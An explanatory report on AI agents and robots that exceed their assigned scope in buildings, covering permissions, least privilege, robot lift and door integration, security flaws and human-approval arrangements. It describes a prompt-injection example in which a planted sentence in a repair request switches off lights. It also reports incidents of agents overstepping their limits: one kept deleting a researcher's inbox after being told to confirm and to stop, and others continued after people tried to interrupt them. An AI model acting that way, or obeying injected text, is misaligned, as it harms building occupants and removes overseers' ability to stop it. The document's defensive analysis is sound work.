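# AI Agents That Exceed Their Scope in Buildings: Permissions, Limits and Responsibility

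## What does it mean for an AI agent to exceed its scope in a building?

An AI agent is a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out. The agents that work in buildings are either robots, which clean floors or carry goods, or software agents, which act by calling other programs. Both depend on equipment that also serves the people inside. For example, a delivery robot needs lifts and doors, and a software agent that manages ventilation has to change the settings of fans and valves. An agent exceeds its scope, or overreaches, when it acts outside the task, places, systems and times that the people in charge meant it to have. It can do this without breaking in, because it can have far wider access than its job requires. Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from computer security researchers, who developed it for shared computers in the 1970s.

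### The systems an agent may meet

GAO's *Federal Facility Cybersecurity* (2014), a report to the US Congress by its audit office, lists the main kinds of computer-controlled systems in government buildings: cameras, door access control, fire alarms and sprinklers, heating and ventilation, power and lighting, and lifts. Most offices also have an ordinary network for email and files.

A building management system (BMS), which many engineers call a building automation system, connects several of these. It consists of the computers that monitor and control heating, ventilation, lighting and similar equipment. Each value that someone can read or write, such as a temperature setting or a valve position, is a "point". According to Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026), a large building can have tens of thousands of points, often with inconsistent names and years of undocumented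 changes.

The equipment is operational technology (OT), meaning computers and networks that control physical things, unlike office information systems. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how the parts work. A sensor sends a room's temperature to a controller. If the reading is outside the set limits, the controller signals a box in the air duct to let more or less air through. Doors use credentials, and a credential is anything that proves to a system who is asking. A reader at the door takes the credential from a visitor's badge and sends it to a door controller. An access control server checks the credential against a list of users and privileges, and the door unlocks or stays locked. The system logs every attempt. The server may be in the building or in a cloud data centre.

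Many of these systems once stood alone, but by 2014 GAO found that they often had internet connections, which let technicians install updates remotely. In one example from its report, a firewall protected the tenant's office network, but the control network for heating and ventilation connected directly to the internet. NIST has since warned that links to corporate networks and the cloud significantly increase the risk of attack. NIST also lists fire, door access and physical security among the things that one building automation system may control. A program connected to the heating may therefore have an easier route to the door controls than its installer realises.

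### Robots and software agents in practice

A robot can affect a building physically, by blocking a corridor or a lift, and by sending requests to lifts and doors through interfaces that differ between manufacturers. A software agent can only send requests. It is usually a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, connected to other programs. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) describes such models as the brains of agents that combine language understanding with external tools and actuators, the devices that move a valve or switch a motor.

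It is hard to say how common software agents are in working buildings. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies from 2023 to March 2026 on language models for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Only four had evidence from a pilot, and none reported sustained use in operation. The reviewers judged 63 of the 66 research only and none ready for industry to adopt now.

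Vendors describe a faster pace. R-Zero, a company that connects AI software to existing building management systems, claims to have signed up 5.5 million square feet in roughly three months, according to Climate Control News. This conflicts with the slower account less than it seems to, because most of what R-Zero describes is finding waste and recommending corrections, although its product can also adjust ventilation automatically according to how people use a space. Signed floor area is a poor measure of how much a program changes on its own, and the article does not describe the software as a language model. Software that changes building settings without a person is on the market, but there is almost no independent evidence about how it behaves over months of use.

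### Assigned scope, permission and effective access

In a hypothetical 12-storey office, the facilities manager assigns a cleaning robot to floors 3 to 5. But the robot's lift account works for all floors, and a basement door opens on a command from anything on the building's network. The manager also assigns a software agent to save energy on ventilation. The agent uses an account meant for a human operator of the building management system (BMS), so it can change the heating and lighting too.

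The robot's assigned scope is floors 3 to 5. Its permission, meaning what the access rules allow, covers all twelve floors. Its effective access, meaning everything it can do, also includes opening the basement door. No rule allows this, but nothing prevents it. The software agent's assigned scope is ventilation, and its permission covers whatever an operator may change.

Computer scientists draw a similar distinction between permission and authority. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses permission for what a program may do directly and authority for every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs. In its example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not. If the rules let Alice talk to Bob, and she sends him copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission. Alan Karp gives a simpler example in a mailing-list exchange (Karp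 and Miller, 2026). A user has permission to call a service, and if the service updates a database in response, the user has the authority to make that update.

Neither example comes from a building, but control equipment can provide the same kind of indirect route. NIST describes nested control loops, in which the target of one loop depends on a value from another. Through such loops, an agent with permission to write a single setting can change the behaviour of equipment it has no permission to control, so a list of the points it may write doesn't cover everything it can do.

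Effective access is even wider than Miller and Shapiro's authority, which covers only permitted paths, because it also includes the unchecked basement door. In a narrow technical sense, a door without any check gives everybody permission. But nobody in the invented building ever decided that the robot may enter the basement, and an auditor who reviews the accounts and their privileges will find no sign that it can. Somebody has to test the door to discover that the robot can get in.

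### The kinds of overreach

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined an unauthorised act as one that goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information, and only "possibly" also against the constraints that the system is supposed to enforce. They added that the biggest complication is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. They were thinking of people who share a computer, but the description fits an agent with a valid account and a narrow task just as well.

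An agent can exceed its scope while using a permission it holds. The lift takes the robot to floor 8 because the robot's account is valid for that floor. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with the card game Solitaire on an ordinary computer. The game needs only a window, the player's input and perhaps one file for a saved game, yet it runs with all of the player's rights. It could search the player's email and sell what it found without breaking any of the system's rules. In other cases, as at the basement door, the agent has no permission but nothing stops it.

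Either can begin with the agent's own pursuit of its goal or with an instruction from an outsider. The outsider might speak to a robot in a corridor or use prompt injection, which means planting text in something the agent reads, such as a repair request, so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The combinations look like this in the invented building.

| | The agent's own pursuit of its goal | An outsider's instruction |
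|---|---|---|
| **A permission covers the action, the assignment does not** | The robot finds the tap on floor 5 out of order and rides to floor 8 for water. | A planted sentence in a repair request leads the software agent to switch off the lights on floor 9. |
| **No permission covers the action, nothing prevents it** | The robot opens the basement door because the route to its charger is shorter that way. | A visitor tells the robot to fetch a parcel from the basement, and it opens the door. |

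Each row needs a different repair. A lift account limited to floors 3 to 5 would stop the trip to floor 8 regardless of who or what prompted it, but the basement door would need a separate check. The columns matter when people investigate an incident, because a robot that went looking for water has a different fault from one that obeyed a stranger, even if both end up in the same place.

Overreach can be harmless, and the trip to floor 8 may bother nobody. But the software agent could cause harm while doing its assigned job of ventilation, by cutting the fresh air on a crowded floor until people get headaches. This would be overreach if the manager meant the assignment to include a minimum of fresh air. The definition is awkward here because assigned scope depends on what people meant, and a manager who writes "save energy on ventilation" may not have decided what she wants for a full meeting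 room on a hot afternoon.

An agent's scope is even harder to define when its data feed another system. Mike Gillespie, of the security consultancy Advent-IM, imagines an agent that responds to low occupancy in part of an estate by adjusting the lights, cleaning and heating. At the same time, access permissions tighten, guards' patrols change and contractors get different entry times. He asks who authorised those decisions. The example is hypothetical and comes from an opinion piece, but each step could plausibly follow from the one before, and together they turn an energy task into a decision about who may enter.

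### Why a building differs from an office computer system

Unlike an employee using a spreadsheet, the people on floor 9 may not know that the ventilation agent exists. They did not choose it and cannot opt out of its effects. Security officials and experts told GAO that cyber attacks on building systems could let strangers in, set off false fire alarms, silence alarms in an emergency, or force whole buildings to evacuate. The report also describes a 2009 incident in which a security guard at a Dallas-area hospital loaded a malicious program onto its computers. One of them controlled heating and ventilation for two floors, and according to court records this could have affected patients' medications and treatments. These findings concern human attackers, but they are relevant to AI agents because the equipment responds to a command in the same way whether the sender is malicious or mistaken.

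Some effects also cannot be undone. Nobody can restore a batch of medicine that spent a night too warm, whereas an administrator can often restore a deleted file from a backup. The difference is one of degree, since a sent email is also gone for good and most building settings are easy to put back. Still, the usual emergency measures for office computers work less well in buildings. NIST points out that rebooting, which is normal for an information system, may be unacceptable in OT, where even a moment's downtime can matter and human safety comes first. Switching off an agent also does not reopen a valve it closed. OT components commonly stay in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment, and older ones may lack password protection or error logging.

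Buildings have one protection that office networks mostly lack, the interlock. This is a physical or hard-wired safeguard that blocks an unsafe action whatever the software commands, such as the mechanism that keeps a lift from moving while its doors are open. But an interlock does not check whether an action is part of the agent's assignment. No interlock will stop the robot from riding to floor 8, because the lift can make the trip safely.

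Control of a building may be divided among several parties. GAO found that a private landlord may own and run a building's heating and ventilation while the government agency renting the space owns the door access system. In remarks published by the US National Academies, a speaker said that solving problems in building control systems takes facilities staff, IT staff, manufacturers, designers and contractors working together. Saltzer and Schroeder's definition assumes that one person controls the information and decides what is allowed, but a shared building may have no such person. If the landlord is happy for the robot to fetch water on floor 8 but the law firm renting that floor is not, the same trip is within scope for the landlord and exceeds it for the law firm.

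### Least privilege

The standard remedy for excess access is the principle of least privilege, which says that each user or program should hold only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that each should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, and they added that it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. In the invented building, it would mean a lift account that works only for floors 3 to 5 during cleaning hours, and an account for the software agent that can write only to ventilation points. Miller and Shapiro note that the principle could mean the least permission or the least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. The second reading is more useful for buildings, because an agent with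 a short list of permitted points may still control half the plant room through them. Either reading requires somebody to know in advance what the job needs, which is easy for a timer that starts a fan at seven but much harder for an agent that works out its own steps.

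## How does a robot get permission to open doors and ride lifts?

A robot usually opens doors and operates lifts through requests its software sends over a network, rather than by showing a badge or pressing a button as a visitor would. Equipment in the building turns each request into the electrical signals that open the door or move the lift. How much permission the robot needs depends on what that equipment checks before it acts.

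At Tampines Regional Library, a public library in Singapore, a government pilot project called RMF@TRL connected one service lift and five doors to robots that clean and scan bookshelves. The robots, lift and doors work together through Open-RMF (Robotics Middleware Framework), open-source software that lets robots from different manufacturers share a building. RMF@TRL's *RMF Systems Engineering Handbook* (2022) covers the whole project, and its *Lift and Doors Integration* describes the equipment. This is direct evidence from a building, but it comes from a single pilot.

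### From the task to the lift request

Suppose a robot on level 2 has to scan shelves on level 5. Open-RMF gives it the task and plans a route along "lanes", which the installers draw on a floor plan to mark where robots may drive. RMF@TRL advises installers to agree the lanes with everyone involved, so that no robot ends up in a restricted area. People therefore make the first check on the destination long before the trip begins. The lanes keep Open-RMF from planning a route through the staff office, but they cannot stop a robot that has lost its way, because they exist only in a map file.

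Open-RMF communicates with the robot through a fleet adapter, a program that translates between Open-RMF and the manufacturer's control software. Manufacturers allow different amounts of control, so Open-RMF can direct some robots more closely than others. Still, the system has its best information about which robot is travelling and why at this stage, because the scheduler has just matched a specific robot to a task.

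When the robot needs the lift, Open-RMF sends a lift request every second, through a cloud message service run by Amazon, to a server in the library's server room. Such a service can require a credential from each program that connects, but that credential would identify the coordinating software, not the robot in front of the lift. RMF@TRL describes no separate check of the robot's identity at the server.

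### Translating the request

Every lift and door maker has its own commands, so Open-RMF needs a separate adapter for each type of equipment. In the template for doors, an engineer fills in one function to open the door, one to close it and one to report whether it is open. None of these functions checks whether a given robot is allowed through.

Once an engineer has added a lift or a door in this way, any fleet that joins later can use it. The project's requirements included this sharing between manufacturers to avoid duplicating equipment. The team's preliminary estimate for a second library was about $100,000, roughly 90% less than for the first.

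The same convenience lets access grow without anyone deciding to expand it. If a library lets a shelf-scanning robot use the lift and doors, then buys a security robot a year later, the new robot gets the same access unless somebody restricts it.

### What the lift checks

The server passes the request to a controller box beside the lift on level 6. The box contains a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that switches electrical contacts. For this project the lift's manufacturer added a mode for automated vehicles. In this mode, passengers already inside still reach their floors, but the lift cancels calls from people waiting in the lobbies. Then the buttons stop working, and displays and a loudspeaker announce that an automatic transport is under way. The lift travels to the robot's floor and holds its doors open. Once the robot is inside and the next floor request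 arrives, the doors close and the lift takes the robot to level 5.

The controller makes the first check on the destination that doesn't depend on the robot's own software. It has a list of available floors, and the basement is not on it. Adding the basement would require changes to both the hardware and the software of the box. If a request names a floor that is not on the list, the lift goes back to serving people. The basement door in the invented office lacks a check like this, which works whatever request the robot or its scheduler sends.

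However, the lift uses the same list for every robot. The library's lift would take any connected robot to any floor from 2 to 6, even one whose job is confined to floors 3 to 5. Software further up the chain has to set any narrower limit, through the lanes and the task.

RMF@TRL lists every situation in which the lift stops working for robots:

| Situation | What the lift does | What restores the service for robots |
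|---|---|---|
| Staff turn a key switch to manual | Returns to human use | Staff turn the key back |
| The fire alarm sounds | Goes to the first floor and keeps its doors open | Somebody restarts the controller |
| The requested floor is not on the list | Returns to human use | The software asks for a listed floor |
| The controller loses contact with the server | Returns to human use | Contact resumes |
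| The lift is out of operation | Returns to human use | The lift works again |
| The lift cannot enter robot mode within 10 minutes | Returns to human use | Somebody restarts the controller |
| The lift does not reach the floor within 2 minutes | Returns to human use | Somebody restarts the controller |

These rules are sensible, and most protect the people who need the lift, but none depends on which robot sent the request. The controller acts on any request for a listed floor that comes through the server.

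### Opening the door and releasing the lift

The door that the robot reaches on level 5 is one of five, each with its own controller box connected to the automatic door opener, a motion sensor and the card access system. RMF@TRL does not describe any check of a robot's privileges like the one that a person's badge triggers. A door opens if its box is online and receives an open command. Requests for all five doors travel on one shared channel, so any program allowed to publish on it can presumably send requests to any of the doors.

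The door then stays open until another command closes it. This gives a slow robot time to pass, but people can follow it through. If the connection breaks, the listed response is to mark the door as offline, and the box ignores all requests until it is back online, so a door that was open when the connection failed might stay open. The lift handles the same fault better because it returns to human use when it loses contact. A time limit combined with the motion sensor could provide a similar safeguard for the door, closing it once the robot has had time to pass and nothing is in the way.

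Until the trip ends, the lift stays in robot mode, waits with its doors open and does not respond to anyone else. Its buttons then work again. The two timeouts in the table cover a lift that fails to change mode or fails to arrive, but neither limits how long a robot may keep the lift once it has arrived. A robot that holds the lift for an hour has exceeded its scope in time, even if it goes only where it is allowed.

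In the project's final tests, robots made 20 trips between different pairs of floors, five trips to a charging point, and five trips during which the fire alarm went off. The target was a 95% success rate for tasks. The tests were a reasonable way to check whether robots reach the places they should. However, none of the scenarios had a robot request a floor or door it should not be given, and an owner would need to see that tested before relying on the system to keep robots out of restricted areas.

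### Fire alarms and fire service mode

The Tampines lift overrides the robots completely only in a fire. The building's fire alarm connects directly to the lift, and when it goes off, the lift leaves robot mode at once and goes to the first floor. The controller then ignores all robot requests until somebody restarts it. This comes close to an interlock, because no message from the scheduler can undo it.

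An alarm can immediately take away a robot's access to the lift, but getting the robot out of the way is harder. It should drive to a safe parking spot away from the main evacuation routes. In simulation, robots travelling along their lanes did this, but a robot that was scanning a shelf stayed where it was. As of December 2022, the workaround was for a person to cancel the scanning task, after which Open-RMF sent the robot to park.

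Lift manufacturers now sell these connections as a product. Oitzman (2025), in *Otis shares the secrets to controlling elevators for robots*, interviewed Nick Cope, a design director at the lift maker Otis. Older installations wired one robot to one lift. Otis offers a cloud service that lets a robot company's software call a group of lifts, and Otis says it can connect most of its own equipment from the past 30 years. Cope says Otis has worked with more than 60 robot companies.

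The Otis service also sends information back to the robots. If a lift goes into fire service mode, in which firefighters take control of it, or if a medical team takes it over, the robot's software can be notified and react. Cope says Otis encourages robot companies to consider programming emergency sequences, which is weaker than requiring them. A robot without such a sequence could receive the message and keep waiting in front of the lift that the firefighters need.

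Cope also describes the help Otis gives developers, including documentation, a test environment and advice on how their software should repeat a failed request. He does not explain who decides which floors a robot may visit. The article reports that Otis treats robots as building occupants, but in a secured building the human occupants have badges that limit where they can go. A robot needs an equivalent limit, and an owner who buys a lift connection should ask whether the connection includes one.

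### What the Singapore standard covers

Singapore has a national standard, SS 713, that sets requirements for connecting robots with lifts and automated doorways. According to the official summary, Singapore Standards eShop's *SS 713:2025* (2025), it defines the minimum data they must exchange, the hardware, and safety considerations, for both digital lift controls and older ones that use separate electrical signals. It also covers what robots, lifts and doors communicate during a fire evacuation or a power failure.

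SS 713 replaced Technical Reference 93, which Singapore Standards eShop's *TR 93:2021* (2021) lists as withdrawn on 28 March 2025. The summary of Technical Reference 93 mentions data exchange and hardware but not emergencies, so SS 713 seems to have added fire and power failure to the stated scope. A companion document, Technical Reference 130, covers robots and the central systems that command them. *Singapore Champions Robotics Adoption And Talent Development With New Open-source Initiatives*, a press release from the country's public research agency, A*STAR, presents the two as national standards for robot interoperability, which means that different makers' products can work together.

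The summary of SS 713 does not cover access rights, including which robots may use a lift, which floors each may reach, and who can withdraw that access. An owner should therefore not take compliance with the standard as proof that anyone has settled these questions, because two products can exchange messages correctly and still send a robot to the wrong floor.

The standard does solve a real problem. Changi General Hospital's *Robot-Lift Integration Challenge* explains that robots usually need either a person to help them between floors or a lift of their own, and few buildings have room for extra lifts. The hospital worked with the lift maker KONE on a system that lets robots share ordinary lifts with people and other robots. The partners then set up a test site at the Galen, a commercial building, with plans for cleaning, security, delivery and concierge robots. They wanted to minimise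 the integration work for robot companies. KONE's own account, in Archify's *KONE contributes to Singapore's Technical Reference 93*, similarly promotes a common architecture for any model of robot, lift or door, although conventional lifts need upgraded controllers first.

An engineer who spends a week connecting a robot to a lift is likely to ask where the robot should be allowed to go. If a standard connection cuts that work to an afternoon, nobody may ask. Standard connections therefore make it more important for the owner to grant access in a separate step, with a list of permitted floors and doors for each robot and a date when its access ends.

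### JekyllBot:5 and the server that did not check

The Tampines design depends on the server in the middle, because the lift and doors act on whatever it sends them. A case from 2022 shows what can happen when such a server is badly designed. Security researchers found flaws that human attackers could have exploited, which the manufacturer has since fixed. The case did not involve an AI agent exceeding its scope, but the same kind of equipment was at risk.

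The security company Cynerio found five flaws in the software for Aethon TUG robots, which carry medicine and supplies in hundreds of hospitals, and named them JekyllBot:5. According to Cynerio's *JekyllBot:5* (2022), one central server was in constant contact with the robots, lift control panels and the computers staff used to manage the fleet. A Cynerio researcher working at a customer's hospital first noticed odd network traffic that seemed to involve the lift and door sensors. That traffic led to the robots' server, and from there to a web portal with maps of the hospital and pictures from the robots' cameras.

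The main mistake was relying on security checks in the browser. Staff controlled the robots through a web page, and the code that enforced the security rules ran in each user's browser. The server then carried out requests without checking them again. This restricts honest users who stay within the page, but people control their own browsers and can bypass the checks by sending requests directly to the server. In a sound design, the server checks every request, and the browser's checks are only a convenience.

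*Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, classes two of the server's flaws as missing authorisation, one of which let a person without an account create new administrators. Another flaw, which CISA gave a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, let outsiders take control of the robots without logging in.

There is less evidence about lifts and doors. Cynerio reports that an attacker could have made a robot call or ride a lift, and could have shut down lifts and doors. Its researchers saw the controls for this in the portal but did not try most of them, because using them in a hospital would have been dangerous. CISA's advisory mentions control of robots and exposure of information, but not interference with lifts or doors. Cynerio also has a commercial interest, because it sells protection for hospital devices. Its claim is still plausible because the server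 had a working connection to the lift panels. The hospital had given its robots access to the lifts, and anyone who could reach the server could use that access.

The hospital where Cynerio found the flaws had not connected its robots to the internet, but several others had, and the researchers found they could control those robots from their own laboratory. Aethon corrected the flaws in version 24 of the server software and checked firewalls at every site. CISA knew of no public tools for exploiting the flaws. HC3's *ICS Advisory* (2022), an alert from the US health department's cybersecurity centre, passed the warning to the health sector on 13 April. CISA also recommended isolating such systems from the internet and from business networks, which would limit who can send requests but would not make the server check them.

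In the Tampines handbook, RMF@TRL states that cybersecurity "was not a primary consideration". The team reasoned that the library could manage without shelf scanning and cleaning for a while, and that the system stored no sensitive data. The project's list of planned documents does include a cybersecurity risk assessment. But the team's reasoning is about losing the robots, and the server also controls five doors connected to the card access system. For those doors, an unauthorized person controlling the server would be worse than the server failing.

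### A police perimeter in Chandler, Arizona

The library's lanes and floor list are permanent, but the places where a robot should not go can change within minutes. This happened on a public street in June 2026. KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026) reports that a robot called Dot, owned by the delivery company DoorDash, was on its way to deliver food in Chandler, Arizona, when it came upon a SWAT team, an armed police unit for high-risk situations, setting off flash-bang explosives at the window of a house. Officers ordered the robot to turn around. According to ClickOnDetroit's *DoorDash robot rolls up on SWAT standoff* (2026), it did not, and police had to call a DoorDash technician.

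Geo News (2026) dates the incident to 15 June and adds that no operator was on the scene. Accounts of the robot's movements differ. *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation* reports that the robot kept driving towards the restricted area after the officers' commands. Editors at Officer.com, a police trade site, produced that article with the help of generative AI tools. DoorDash's spokesperson said the robot stopped and waited safely while the authorities managed the scene. Both accounts can be true if the robot kept going for a while and then stopped. Nobody reported an injury, and the technician took the robot away in a truck.

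DoorDash maintains that the robot behaved as intended, according to La Nación's *¡Salí de ahí!*. If so, the design was inadequate for this situation, because the police wanted the robot to leave and it could not take that instruction from them. DoorDash's promotional page, *Meet Dot*, says the robot has safely handled road closures and emergency vehicles in testing, but a police perimeter may not look like either. La Nación also reports that a delivery robot drove into a taped-off crime scene in Los Angeles in 2022 and that two others rolled into a police incident earlier in 2026, so the Chandler incident was not the first of its kind.

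The robot's delivery was within its assigned scope when it set out. The police then closed part of its route, but the robot was not notified. Robots need a way to receive temporary boundaries, and California's rules for autonomous vehicles include one. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, local emergency officials can send manufacturers a geofencing directive, which marks an area on the map as closed. The manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave that area within two minutes of receiving the directive. Manufacturers must also give emergency crews access to a manual override and a two-way communication link with a response time of 30 seconds.

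Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* records that the state adopted the rules on 28 April 2026 and that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. They came too late for Chandler and would not have applied in Arizona anyway. They are still a good model for buildings, because a named group of people can declare the boundary, the message goes to whoever controls the whole fleet, there is a deadline, and a person standing next to the machine can act if the message fails.

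Suppose a pipe bursts in the invented office and a security guard closes floor 4. The cleaning robot, which was allowed on floors 3 to 5, is now allowed only on floors 3 and 5. If the guard can only tell the scheduler, a robot that misses the update can still take a lift to floor 4, so the lift and door controllers need the new boundary too. The closure should also have an end time or a person responsible for ending it. Otherwise somebody will eventually clear it by hand in a hurry, and may also clear a restriction that is still needed.

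A robot that is already on floor 4 needs a different instruction. Stopping is the easiest thing to program and often the safest, but a stopped robot can block a corridor during an evacuation. The Tampines library has a key switch that lets staff withdraw the lift from every robot at once, without a password or a call to the manufacturer. This is only part of what the guard would want, because the switch cannot close a single floor and does not move a robot that is already there.

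Letting anyone nearby direct a robot is risky. If Dot had turned around for anyone who shouted at it, a thief could have sent it down an alley. One reasonable compromise is to let anybody stop a robot, with a large button for example, but require a credential to move it or change where it may go. A prankster could still delay a delivery but not redirect it. Guards and firefighters must already carry the credential, because nobody will look up a manufacturer's password during a flood.

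## What may software agents change in a building, and when must a person approve?

A software agent's mistakes are usually harder to see than a robot's, because the agent only changes a value in the building management system (BMS). The first sign of a mistake may be a stuffy meeting room an hour later. Having a person approve the agent's changes can catch some mistakes, but experiments with office software suggest that people approve many requests they should refuse. In published research on heating and ventilation, a person nearly always decides or checks, but vendors now offer products that can act with less supervision.

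### Four levels of responsibility

Neubauer and colleagues, who found no sustained use of language models in the 66 heating and ventilation studies they reviewed, also classified each study by who has the last word before the equipment responds. They use four levels:

| Level | What the language model does | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Recommends an action | Decides and carries it out | A suggested repair |
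| Generates for review | Writes code, a report or a set of parameters | Reviews it before use | A draft energy model of the building |
| Autonomous, low risk | Issues commands that take effect at once | Gives no approval beforehand | Comfort temperature settings |
| Autonomous, high risk | Issues commands that affect safety | Gives no approval beforehand | Emergency ventilation or boiler shutdown |

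Four of the 66 studies reached the third level and none reached the fourth. In the other 62, a person decides or reviews. The four autonomous systems ran on simulated buildings or recorded data, so none of them changed the air in an occupied room.

The reviewers see the empty fourth level as a sign of restraint among researchers, which is probably part of the explanation. They also note that live trials need instrumented offices, months of work and willing occupants, which most research groups cannot arrange. One person did all the classification. The review is good evidence of what researchers have tested, but it is weak evidence of what companies have installed because it leaves out vendors' demonstrations.

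The line between the two autonomous levels also depends on the room. Raising the temperature by two degrees is a matter of comfort in an open-plan office but could spoil the stock in a pharmacy's storeroom. An owner who lets an agent change "comfort settings" needs to check which rooms those settings affect.

The main live trial of control in the review is Office-in-the-Loop, which ran in an office with 30 workers over two periods spanning about seven and a half weeks. A language model issued temperature settings based on heat maps, sensor readings and feedback from the occupants. The researchers reported energy savings of 47.9% and a 26.4% gain in comfort. Neubauer and colleagues describe the trial as having a human in the loop and mention the occupants' feedback as a safeguard. But workers can complain of the cold only after a setting has taken effect, whereas an operator who must approve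 each setting can stop it beforehand. "Human in the loop" can mean either arrangement, so a buyer should ask a vendor which one applies.

The term "field study" also needs careful reading. According to the reviewers, the methods section of one "field study" of a hospital's cooling plant describes tests in a simulation of the plant.

### Products announced in 2026

In October 2026 Honeywell Technologies, a large maker of building controls, introduced Forge Cognition, which connects AI agents to a customer's existing systems. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) repeats the company's claim that the product can "autonomously coordinate actions" across those systems. Customers choose a manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and operators can override the software at any time.

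The applications Honeywell lists are more modest than this claim. Agents sort alarms, look for equipment likely to fail, and run simulations so that operators can compare ways of saving energy. In each case the software mainly helps an operator, who then acts. EBI One, a control platform that Honeywell presented in November, likewise uses Forge Cognition to inform operators' actions, according to Climate Control News' *AI-powered building operations* (2026). Most of these uses are advisory on the reviewers' scale.

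Honeywell names six pilot sites for Forge Cognition, including a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore and a campus of the chip maker Nvidia. The announcement gives no results from these sites and does not specify which mode they use. A pilot in autonomous mode would provide much better evidence of what happens when the agents act alone than one in manual mode.

Control Global's *Honeywell’s AI tools ease the move from automation to autonomy* gives one figure from a customer's site. A Honeywell speaker said the company had connected 100,000 assets for Nvidia and helped Nvidia reduce nuisance alarms by 90%. The 90% figure is the vendor's own, and it concerns alarms, not control of equipment.

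Sorting alarms can still affect safety. Suppose one agent manages the ventilation and another classifies alarms. If the first makes a mistake and the second marks the resulting alarm as a nuisance, the operator may never look at it. The second agent does not control any equipment, so it would count as advisory, yet the operator's supervision of the first agent depends on it. According to Honeywell Technologies (2026), its alarm agent improves through operators' feedback. This helps if operators judge alarms carefully, but an operator who dismisses them out of habit could teach the agent to do the same.

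Agents can also work with door systems. In March 2026, Acre Security opened a research preview of Acre Via, an agent that an operator can ask in ordinary language to create a cardholder or change somebody's access level. SiliconANGLE's *Acre Security launches Acre Via AI assistant for physical access control systems* (2026) reports that the agent prepares the change and a person must explicitly confirm it before it goes live. Approving each action suits this task because the operator has just asked for the change and knows what it should look like.

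Brivo, another access control company, has opened its programming interface to AI agents that write software. *When Access Control Gets a Brain*, a trade commentary in SecurityInfoWatch, describes agents that can build and ship connections to other systems on their own. One of the new integrations Brivo lists lets a gym chain grant or revoke entry according to whether members have paid, although Brivo does not say an agent wrote it. If an agent did write such a program, ordinary software would control the doors afterwards. A manager who approved the program would be approving thousands of later decisions about who gets in. If the agent had misread the payment records, the program could lock members out without a new request for approval.

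Other tools give an agent direct control. *UniFi Access MCP Server*, a program listed on PyPI, the public library of Python software, connects an AI assistant to the UniFi Access door system. The assistant can then lock and unlock doors, change access schedules, and create or revoke cards and PINs. The sample settings use an account called "admin", which is convenient for a first test but a poor choice for a building in use. The listing shows that the connection is possible, but neither it nor the vendors' announcements show how many buildings use the program or whether anyone confirms the commands.

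### Google's data-centre cooling

Automatic control without approval of each change predates these products. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had a system that recommended changes to data centre cooling for operators to make. The operators learned from it but reported that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes the system that replaced it.

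Every five minutes, the new system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks, which are not language models, predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system discards actions when it has low confidence in the outcome and checks the rest against safety limits that the operators have set. It then sends the chosen actions to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and conventional rules then control the cooling.

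DeepMind reported average energy savings that rose from 12% at the start to about 30% after some months. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports smaller savings, of about 9% and 13%, from later live experiments at two other commercial facilities. Both accounts come from the companies that built the systems.

Google's operators went from carrying out individual recommendations to setting limits and supervising. This was reasonable in a data centre, which has many sensors, professional staff and a goal that engineers can state in numbers. Writing down everything that matters is harder in an office. Google's operators could set a maximum temperature for the cooling water, but nobody in an office building is likely to have entered a limit for the evening when the law firm on floor 9 has 60 guests.

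### Three ways to involve a person

Suppose the energy agent in the invented office proposes to reduce ventilation overnight. The facilities manager could approve each change individually, such as slowing the fan for floor 6, and the software would hold each command until she accepted it.

She could instead approve a plan by reading the schedule for the whole night and accepting it once. The software would then allow only the commands that match it, and the agent would need a new approval for anything else. This takes much less of her time, but she has to judge the plan before she knows what will happen that night.

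In the third arrangement, notification with a right to stop, the agent makes the change and notifies a person, who can cancel or reverse it. This works only if the person responds before the change does harm. A large room may take an hour to become uncomfortably cold, which leaves time to reverse a heating change, but a stranger can walk through a door seconds after it unlocks.

Evidence from other computer systems suggests that people often lack this chance to step in. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses incidents in which people's interaction with agents failed. In 54 of 60 incidents in one group, people regained control only after the agent had begun or completed a consequential action. In 17 of 42 incidents in another group, agents continued after people tried to interrupt them. The collection consists of failures, so these numbers do not measure how often a stop command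 works in general, but they show why an owner should test the stop button before relying on it.

All three arrangements also need software that the agent cannot bypass. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text that the agent had read, and nothing blocked the deletions. In Yan's prototype, a separate program receives every request the agent sends to another service and forwards it, blocks it or asks a person to decide. A building would need the same kind of program between the agent and the BMS.

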